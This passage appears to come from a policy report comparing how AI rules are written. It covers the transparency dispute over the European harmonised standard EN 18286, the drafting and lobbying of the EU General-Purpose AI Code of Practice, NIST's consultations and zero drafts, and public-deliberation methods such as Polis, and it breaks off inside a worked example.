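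Making standards free to read would not eliminate all of that income. CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept "free readability" of harmonised standards while defending their copyright. An applicant only needs to read the text, but a company building its procedures around a standard will want copies that its staff can search, annotate and share, and some companies would presumably keep paying for those.

American courts have gone further in allowing reuse. US agencies often make a private standard binding by citing it in a regulation, and federal law requires only that the text be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. This may mean a read-only website or a visit to an office in Washington. But in 2002 a federal appeals court let Peter Veeck post the building codes of two Texas towns online, although a private organisation had written them and claimed copyright. In 2023 another appeals court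 ruled that Public.Resource.Org, the same group as in the European case, could post standards that regulators had incorporated into law, because free, non-commercial posting was fair use.

The second American case also bears on the argument about money. Public.Resource.Org had been posting such standards for 15 years, and the judges noted that the standards organisations had produced no economic analysis showing harm to their sales, despite having a strong incentive to do so. These organisations work in a different market from the European bodies, and free copies would be easier to find on an official EU website than on a campaigner's. Still, the case is the best available evidence that free access need not ruin a standards body.

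### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

A charity that reads EN 18286 will learn what a provider has to do, but not who proposed a clause or had a stricter version removed. On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was then drafting EN 18286. Two months later it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the complaint had to be about the Commission's supervision of them. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the case file, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2025).

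By then the Commission had answered the original request. Its digital department said it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and did not hold documents showing who employed the experts. The claim about employers is fairly convincing, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Someone would first have to collect the information about employers.

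The answer is weaker for the minutes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office and a few colleagues elsewhere can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents. Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and has in its possession. It is legally debatable whether this includes files that officials can open on another organisation's server. If it doesn't, the Commission could withhold the drafting record of a future EU law from the public by never downloading it. The Commission can obtain papers when it needs them, since it gave the Ombudsman's team documents from the standards bodies to inspect.

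In February 2026 the Commission also explained why it would refuse access even to papers it held. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effects until the Commission cites it, and that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions never become law. It concluded that there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in their disclosure under that judgment. It said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, so it "must refuse".

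The first step is sound as far as the 2024 judgment goes, because that judgment rests on people's need to know the law, and a draft is not yet law. But the Court never held that this is the only public interest that can override a commercial one. In 2013 it ruled against the Council of the EU, which had tried to hide which governments proposed which changes to a draft law. The Court accepted that citizens need such information while a text is still under discussion to take part in democratic debate. The Commission could reply, correctly, that a standard is a technical measure and not legislation, but EN 18286 now has legal effects in every member state.

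The strength of the commercial argument also depends on the document. A nearly finished draft can replace the standard that national bodies sell, so releasing it for free could plausibly cost them money. It seems unlikely that anyone would have bought the agenda of Working Group 2, or decided against buying EN 18286 after reading it. The Commission treats all preparatory papers alike and does not explain in its reply how releasing a list of employers would reduce sales.

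Candour and privacy are better reasons for some secrecy. JTC 21's experts follow a code of conduct that forbids them to reveal who said what in a meeting, beyond what is in the official minutes, without consent. A company engineer may be more willing to admit that her firm's test doesn't work if the admission stays confidential. In a 2010 case about a meeting between officials and brewers, the Court let the Commission withhold participants' names because the company asking for them had not shown why it needed them. These reasons support editing the minutes or leaving out individuals' names, but not hiding which organisations take part.

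Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. The Commission objected that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies from JTC 21, but this overstates the difficulty. The 2016 decision on expert groups requires people appointed in a personal capacity to be independent, but it also lets companies, unions and associations take part openly as organisations if they join the EU's lobbying register. JTC 21 could adopt the rules for organisations and keep its engineers. The Commission also objected that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that set their own internal rules. This objection is harder to answer because it depends on what the Commission can legally require of them.

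### The Ombudsman's letter and her request

European Ombudsman Anjinho took up that question in a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She acknowledged that the reply had clarified how officials monitor JTC 21, but pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. Because it "did not take a position" on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, the Commission could not treat the 2024 judgment as settling the matter against disclosure. She asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more transparency during drafting, and how it would handle requests for the documents.

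The Commission has some means of pressure. Its request for AI standards already requires reports on participation, and the next request could also require CEN and CENELEC to publish the number of experts from each type of employer. The standards bodies may refuse a request, but they also receive EU grants, to which the Commission could attach conditions. They must also send the Commission any draft it asks for. None of this needs a new law, though a standards body that objected strongly enough could slow down work that is already late.

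On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. She wants the Commission to ensure better conduct by the organisations that draft the standards, which suggests that she did not accept their private status as a complete answer. The Commission can decline, since the Ombudsman has no power to compel it. In Bovens's terms, she is a forum that can question and judge but can impose few consequences beyond publicity and a report to the European Parliament.

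In February the Commission could say that no AI standard had legal effects, but it lost that argument when EN 18286 was cited. The public now has a right to read that standard, which was written by Working Group 2, the same group whose minutes Corporate Europe Observatory requested. The Commission would have to rely on the narrower claim that preparatory papers stay outside EU law even after the standard has become part of it.

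### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October, seven weeks before the Ombudsman's request, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. Its main aims are speed and competitiveness. According to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a Commission official had called the revision a core element of the EU's competitiveness plan at an expert hearing in March. The Commission now expects it to save companies €300 million a year. However, several parts also affect public access.

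The clearest change is free access to finished standards. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission wants to codify the Court's rulings and make standards developed under EU law available through dedicated repositories. Anyone could then read EN 18286 online without filing a formal request under Regulation 1049/2001. CEN and CENELEC had already agreed in principle to let people read standards for free, so the harder negotiations will probably concern copying and compensation.

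The proposal would also strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. The financial help seems narrower, since Eunews reports that national bodies would have to reduce the cost of participation for small and medium-sized firms. Charities and unions face the same costs, often with less income.

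Other parts of the proposal would make the system faster, with binding deadlines and a digital platform for tracking progress in real time. The Commission would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, and could turn to other standards organisations for urgent or very specialised work. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* adds that outside specifications would be subject to defined conditions and safeguards. Those safeguards matter because an industry consortium may have no public enquiry and no seat for ANEC or ETUC. If its text helps companies show compliance with EU law, affected people could lose even the limited access they have in JTC 21.

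The Commission also wants to let companies use interim results to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. This would help firms that face a legal deadline without a standard. But it conflicts with the Commission's position in the Ombudsman's case, which rests on drafts having no legal effects. If an unfinished text gave a company even part of the presumption of conformity, the reasoning in James Elliott would suggest that it too forms part of EU law and that the public may read it.

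Common specifications, which the Commission can write itself, would get clearer conditions for their use as a fallback. CEN and CENELEC had asked for the same model article on them in every product law, so that the conditions would not vary. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, accepts them only in well-defined exceptional cases and calls for clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness in their drafting. Civil society might welcome common specifications because they come from a public institution that must answer access requests, and because no private body can claim sales income from them. But it might also worry that a few officials working quickly could consult fewer people than a slow committee does.

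ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026) reports that, under a provision aimed at China and other rivals, the Commission could restrict work on sensitive products, case by case, to organisations from the EU and like-minded countries. To apply such a restriction, a standards body would have to know whom its experts work for and, for consultants, who their clients are. The provision could therefore have the unintended benefit of making standards bodies collect the information that Corporate Europe Observatory asked for, though they could still keep it secret.

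The proposal answers the campaigners' four demands unevenly:

| Demand | Commission's reply, February 2026 | Proposal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish experts' affiliations | Does not hold the information | New transparency requirements, which may or may not cover this |
| Make consultants name their clients | Expert-group rules do not fit | The same |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Must refuse, to protect commercial interests | The same |
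| Balance the interests represented | Already a priority, with grants and reporting duties | Stronger duties on European and national bodies |

The proposal partly answers the Ombudsman's question about legal instruments. A regulation that imposes transparency requirements on the standards bodies would end the argument that their procedures are purely an internal matter. The public would gain more if those requirements covered agendas, minutes and participants' employers than if they only added to what the bodies report to the Commission. Her other question, about access requests, falls mainly under Regulation 1049/2001. Parliament could address both questions by adding a short list of what every committee working on a harmonised standard must publish, starting with agendas, the organisations represented and the reasons for rejecting enquiry comments.

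Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and laws of this kind usually take more than a year to pass. By then JTC 21 may have finished its standards on datasets and bias under the present rules, so the Commission's response to the Ombudsman matters more for those standards than the proposal does.

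## Codes and frameworks that regulators open to consultation

A public authority can bypass the standards committees by writing the rules itself, or appointing people to write them, and inviting comments on each draft. This lets many more people take part, because nobody needs a seat on a national committee. But commenters have no vote, and the drafters rarely have to explain why they rejected a suggestion. The EU wrote its code for general-purpose AI models this way, and in the United States, NIST uses a similar method for its AI guidance.

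### Drafting the General-Purpose AI Code

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting these duties. Outside experts wrote the code in a process organised by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

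The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside a company.

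Each round of drafting had the same steps:

1. The chairs published a draft.
2. Participants discussed it in online working group meetings.
3. Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops.
4. Participants sent written comments, usually within two to four weeks.
5. The chairs wrote the next version.

| Version | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
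| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No further comments |

The chairs had three weeks to revise the first draft in response to comments. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they acknowledged that they had focused on clarifications and added detail because time was short. They had more than 14 weeks after the last comment deadline, but the plenary did not get a fourth draft to comment on.

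The process was much larger than anything in JTC 21. The AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 feedback responses in its closing message, reposted in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that industry experts made up roughly 20% of participants. The rest included civil society organisations, academics, rights-holders and independent experts. Companies and consultancies made up 55% in the campaigners' count of JTC 21.

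The European Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board both judged the finished Code adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google later signed, as did Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

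Signing the Code has moderate legal value. Signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties. Other providers must find another way, which may take more time and work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Codes of practice do not give signatories a presumption of conformity, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says they do. The law firm Crowell & Moring also advises in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

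### Discrimination and copyright across the drafts

The chairs published three drafts, so outsiders can see some of what changed, which they cannot do with JTC 21's working papers. The treatment of discrimination changed a great deal. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess and reduce, from "additional risks for consideration", which were largely optional. It classed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as systemic.

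Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the optional group of risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that both companies argued for this in identical wording in confidential papers for member states' governments. The third draft made the change, requiring a provider to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

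Suppose a company builds hiring software on a large language model. Under the second draft, the model's provider would have had to check for large-scale discrimination itself. Under the third, the provider could leave the check to the software company if it decided that the danger came from how recruiters used the model. Civil society organisations protested against shifting responsibility from model providers to the companies that build on their models.

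Members of the European Parliament also objected. In March 2025 a group that included Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act, expressed "grave concern" to the Commission that the drafts were watering down the law, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. They got little of what they wanted. An appendix to the final Code names fundamental rights as one of five types of risk, but its list of specified systemic risks has only four entries:

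- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* finds almost no reference to fundamental rights in this list, apart from a limited one under manipulation.

The order of events fits the campaigners' view that the companies got the text changed, and the identical wording suggests that the two firms coordinated or used a common source. Neither proves that the chairs acted because of the lobbying. The chairs also had a possible legal reason to take discrimination off the list. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a large one. But the same definition expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have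 kept discrimination on the list. A published reply to the comments on this point would have shown which argument persuaded them.

The copyright chapter moved in the companies' direction as well. Earlier drafts would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft complained that the measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required providers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. It also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a similar phrase. Writers' organisations, which had taken part throughout, opposed these changes. An anonymous participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation of models was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

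### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025. Their main complaint was about the separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the AI Office never sent them the minutes it had promised.

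Everyone else took part through the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and had to apply for a speaking slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

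Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the providers were already on their fourth round of workshops. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, recalled being told at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to accept because the Commission itself wrote that providers, as the Code's "main addressees", would attend dedicated workshops with the chairs in addition to the plenary.

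Before the investigation appeared, the chairs had written a statement introducing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in which they called themselves independent and said they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They may well have intended this, but their statement does not address the specific complaints about the workshops and the missing minutes.

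A better defence of the arrangement is that providers know which tests they can run and what a measure would cost. Article 56 of the AI Act also gives them a special role, since it lets the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain therefore saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. These points justify separate technical meetings, but not withholding the minutes or waiting until the text was nearly finished to hold a workshop for everyone else.

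The most serious claim, made by Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, is that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text in the final months of drafting. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for this claim. If the claim is accurate, the companies could argue about the exact wording of the final Code while the other participants could only refer to the third draft.

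Providers could also exert pressure in a way no other participant could, by refusing to sign the voluntary Code. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before publication, that it would not sign. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies. The US government added to the pressure by criticising the Code in a letter to the Commission. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was giving the signatures too much weight, because providers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. They said the Commission could itself adopt the Code, possibly in a stricter version, and make it the official way to assess compliance.

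The AI Office hired the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone had received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that the Commission should have rejected the contractors. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. With 1,600 responses and only a few weeks for each draft, the chairs must have depended on summaries, so the people who wrote them could influence which objections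 received attention.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participating civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them, although they knew the Commission could cite their presence as evidence of support.

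### The code on AI-generated content

The EU used the same general method for its 2026 code on the transparency of AI-generated content. The code covers marks and labels that show when AI has produced or altered an image, video, sound recording or text. One working group dealt with the companies whose systems generate the content and another with the organisations that publish it.

WITNESS took part in the drafting and is also working on watermarks in JTC 21. It wanted marks to show how a video was made without revealing who made it, because the same mark that helps a fact-checker could help a government find a human rights activist. A group with two staff can press this point in a code within months, but a standard may take years. Engineers still need a standard to specify how software embeds and detects the mark, so the group has to follow both.

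The Act's transparency duties became enforceable in August 2026, and the marking requirement applied in full from December. Companies had a code to use that year, but the standards for high-risk systems were late.

### NIST's risk framework and "zero drafts"

NIST's AI guidance is not backed by a law like the AI Act. In 2020 Congress directed the agency to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. NIST began with a formal request for information, then invited comments on a concept paper and two full drafts. It also held three large workshops and many smaller meetings. The process took about 18 months, and NIST posted the written comments on its website.

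NIST did not have to answer the comments individually. When a US federal agency writes a binding rule through the usual notice-and-comment procedure, it must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* in 2015. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important objection. This duty does not apply to voluntary guidance, even if the guidance later acquires some legal weight. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI.

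In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to bring more people into the writing of formal standards. It prepares a detailed "zero draft" with public input and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST describes the process in five steps:

1. It proposes topics and asks which ones matter most.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each chosen topic.
3. It writes a first full draft after receiving comments.
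4. It revises the draft in further rounds.
5. It submits the result to a standards body, whose members can change it.

A patients' association can send an email at any of the first four stages without paying a fee or joining a committee. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz lists other channels, including a NIST consortium and listening sessions that outside organisations can host. Comments become part of the public record, so input to a zero draft is more open than input to EN 18286. But NIST warns that the drafts remain its own proposals and will probably change once a standards body takes them up. At that point the association has to go through the usual committee, with its travel costs and national votes.

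Work is under way on how to document models and datasets for the public and on how to test and evaluate AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology commented on the documentation outline and asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In the hiring example, a description of the system could reveal the score below which the employer rejects an applicant, which a description of the model would not. NIST published a full draft in July 2026 and still gave its scope as "model and dataset documentation", so the center's comment evidently did not widen the main subject, although it may have influenced details.

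The pilot has also been slow for a project meant to accelerate standards. The first full draft on documentation came 16 months after the project began, and a standards body still has to turn it into a standard. Early agreement may shorten that later stage, but nobody can measure this until at least one draft has completed it.

### AI agents and changes of government

NIST's newest work concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as managing email or buying goods. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure these agents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), CAISI said only that responses "may inform" its work. A month later, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies,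 open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI in particular sectors.

Another part of NIST consulted on how an organisation can identify an AI agent and control what it may do. It received more than 600 responses, which "directly shaped" ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, sets out the principles. One is that each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Another is that the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Both would help a customer whose money an agent had spent by mistake. For respondents to judge how much their comments shaped the principles, NIST would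 need to show, at least roughly, which comments informed which principles.

Some consultations are narrower. In autumn 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that feedback came from a task group within a NIST consortium. A workshop on the subject took place in May, but commenting through a consortium is easier for organisations that already belong to it.

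NIST belongs to the executive branch, so a new president can change its guidance without asking the people who commented on it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has since begun the revision. The 2023 text lists fairness "with harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and warns that AI systems can worsen inequitable outcomes. If the revision removes such passages, a company that follows the framework and sells hiring software could have less reason to test for unequal treatment.

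The Action Plan came from an elected government, which has a stronger claim to set policy than a few hundred commenters have, and the White House invited public comments before writing it. But the order fixed the outcome on these subjects before NIST consulted anyone about the revision. People who still want the framework to cover misinformation can comment on the next draft, but NIST staff have been told to remove the topic.

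By autumn 2026, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This followed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in many documents. The new term could complicate standards work, because ISO and IEC have spent years agreeing on what "artificial intelligence" means.

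### What government AI institutes contribute

Standards bodies can standardise a test only after somebody has developed and tried it. Governments have set up AI safety and security institutes partly to develop and try such tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are suited to standard-setting because they have technical expertise, international contacts and the authority of a public body. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also do not depend on selling documents, so they can publish their methods for free. In August 2024, however, they still had a fairly limited part in writing standards.

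Bodies such as CAISI have since contributed mainly through draft methods and guidance. For example, CAISI has worked on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until March 2026 and covers practices that would make results valid and reproducible. Two laboratories that test the same model with different instructions or numbers of attempts may get different scores. An agreed method would let a regulator compare their results.

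Governments can then take the methods to ISO. At a panel in India in February 2026, Lee Wan Sie of the Singapore government said she hoped to get testing methods through ISO's process within a year, according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said the matter was urgent for companies because regulation already refers to standards that do not exist. Most of the other panellists also came from companies or industry bodies. Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, repeatedly raised the question of what result is "good enough", which she thought needed agreement well beyond any single group.

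The 2024 paper compares three groupings of countries that could cooperate on standards, rating each for speed, legitimacy and expertise. It rates a group of like-minded states with AI institutes high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. Yet its example of a suitable task for this group is setting safety thresholds for the most advanced models. Thresholds are a poor choice for the grouping with the least legitimacy because they require a judgment about how much risk to impose on people, which an institute's expertise doesn't settle. The institutes would do better to supply measurements and leave the limits to a process with wider participation.

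ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as the government's primary point of contact for industry on testing and joint research. This role gives CAISI access to models and engineers, but consumer groups and unions have no comparable point of contact.

### How the processes compare

| | European harmonised standard | General-Purpose AI Code | NIST framework | NIST zero draft |
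|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Committee experts | Chairs appointed by the AI Office | NIST staff | NIST staff, then a standards body |
| Speed | About 21 months for EN 18286 | Just over 11 months from call to publication | About 18 months | 16 months to the first full draft |
| Openness of the record | Enquiry draft public, working papers closed | Drafts public, provider workshops closed | Drafts and comments public | Drafts and comments public |
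| Right to vote | National standards bodies | None for participants | None | None until a standards body takes over |
| Duty to answer comments | Experts must resolve each one, without publishing reasons | None to individual participants | None | None |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | Helps to show compliance, no presumption | Voluntary, but some laws refer to it | None |

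None of these processes is best on every count. The European committee has the strongest duty to deal with comments, but it does so in private. NIST keeps the most open record, though its documents have the least legal force. The Code's process was the fastest and drew the most participants, but the companies it governs had the best access to its authors.

### Voice, influence and a named author

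Critics of consultation argue that it lets people comment without giving them influence. Arnstein would have called this tokenism, no matter how many people reply. An authority that receives 1,600 responses can cite the number as proof of openness and still follow the advice of ten companies. Commenters who never learn why their suggestions were rejected cannot improve their arguments for the next round, and small organisations may reasonably decide to spend their time elsewhere.

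A duty to respond would make good objections harder to ignore, though it would not give commenters a vote. The usual counterargument is that responding would take too much staff time. If each of the 1,600 responses on the Code contained five separate points and an official needed ten minutes to answer each point, the work would take about 1,330 hours, or four to five weeks for a team of eight (the five points and ten minutes are invented figures). Grouping similar comments would reduce that time considerably.

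A simpler version already exists in California. The state's working group on advanced AI shared a draft report in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with academics, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the comments without naming individuals and explains how the group used them in the final text. Sixty submissions are far easier to handle than 1,600, and the report is not binding, so the group risked less by answering candidly. Still, the Code's chairs could have done the same for the ten or twenty most disputed provisions, starting with discrimination.

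Defenders of the public model reply that a public body named as the author can be held to account in other ways. Parliament can question the Commission, and journalists can challenge its spokesperson. Citizens can also complain to the Ombudsman, who has no power over CEN and CENELEC.

A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances, and asked the Commission to correct this. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. That reply is now the subject of an Ombudsman inquiry that began in February 2026. The Ombudsman has asked the Commission to justify its position, address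 the energy rules themselves, and explain how it would decide whether to give the Code "general validity" across the EU through a formal act.

The complaint got further than it could have against a private standards body, but it also exposed a gap in accountability. The chairs who wrote the disputed clause had finished their work. The Commission, which had appointed them and approved the Code, said it had no power to correct individual provisions. If that is right, no public body can be made to correct a mistake in the Code. The Commission could address this by taking responsibility for each clause when it approves a code and publishing its reasons for any departure from the Act.

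NIST is a clearer case because it writes and revises its own framework. But it answers to the president and Congress, and commenters can hold it to account only through them. Voters get some influence over the general direction of policy every few years, but this gives a job applicant very little say in whether one paragraph on bias stays in the framework.

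## Asking the public and affected communities

Open consultations mostly reach people who already follow a subject, so some governments, researchers and AI companies recruit participants themselves, either by sampling the public or by approaching people affected by a system. Participants don't need technical training or a seat on a committee, but the organiser chooses the question, provides the information and decides whether to act on their answers.

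### Who takes part and who decides

| Method | Who takes part | What they receive | What they produce | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot, often 50 to 150 | Expert hearings over several weekends | Recommendations | The government or company that commissioned it |
| Deliberative poll | A sample of a few hundred or more | Briefing papers, group discussion, answers from experts | Opinions before and after discussion | The same |
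| Opinion mapping | Anyone with the link, or a recruited sample | A short introduction and other people's statements | Votes, new statements and a map of opinion groups | The organiser |
| Co-design | People whom the system affects | A problem or a prototype | Needs, requirements and designs | Usually the developer |
| Public testing | Volunteers or recruited testers | Access to a model and rules for the test | Examples of failures | The model's developer |

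Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, weighted so that they resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. The members question experts and campaigners, then vote on recommendations. Governments differ in how they respond. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a referendum in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some of them, and Parliament weakened others.

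A deliberative poll measures how discussion changes opinion. A sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers without the discussion, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Even a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado results can show a large majority but not a narrow one.

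In co-design, affected people help build the system instead of judging a finished proposal. For example, applicants with chronic illnesses could work with the makers of hiring software on how it should treat gaps in employment. The developer usually makes the final decisions, though not always. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from speakers of te reo Māori to build speech recognition and kept control over who may use the data.

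Unlike the other methods, public testing doesn't need a representative group of people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave, in more than 17,000 conversations. If one participant gets a model to invent a legal rule, that shows the failure can happen. Researchers need a representative sample only to estimate how often it happens to ordinary users. Participants can also bring languages and experiences that a company's own testers lack, but the companies decide which failures to fix.

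### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Opinion mapping can involve far more people than an assembly. The best-known tool is Polis, an open-source program that activists and governments have used, most famously in Taiwan's consultations on Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. The organiser writes some "seed" statements to start the conversation.
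2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add short statements for others to vote on.
3. The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where somebody has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
4. It places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
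5. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

The software then looks for statements that every group tends to support. It gives each statement a score, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus" and others call "group-informed consensus":

score = product over all groups of (A + 1)/(V + 2)

V is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, including those who passed, and A is the number who agreed. The fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 matter only when there are few votes. With no votes the fraction is ½, and one vote to agree raises it to ⅔ instead of 1.

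Suppose 1,000 people discuss hiring software, and Polis sorts them into one group of 900 and another of 100. Everybody votes on two statements. The larger group overwhelmingly supports the first, but most of the smaller group rejects it. Both groups solidly support the second.

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the group of 900 | 855 | 630 |
| Agree in the group of 100 | 20 | 75 |
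| Overall support | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Fraction for the larger group | 856/902 = 0.95 | 631/902 = 0.70 |
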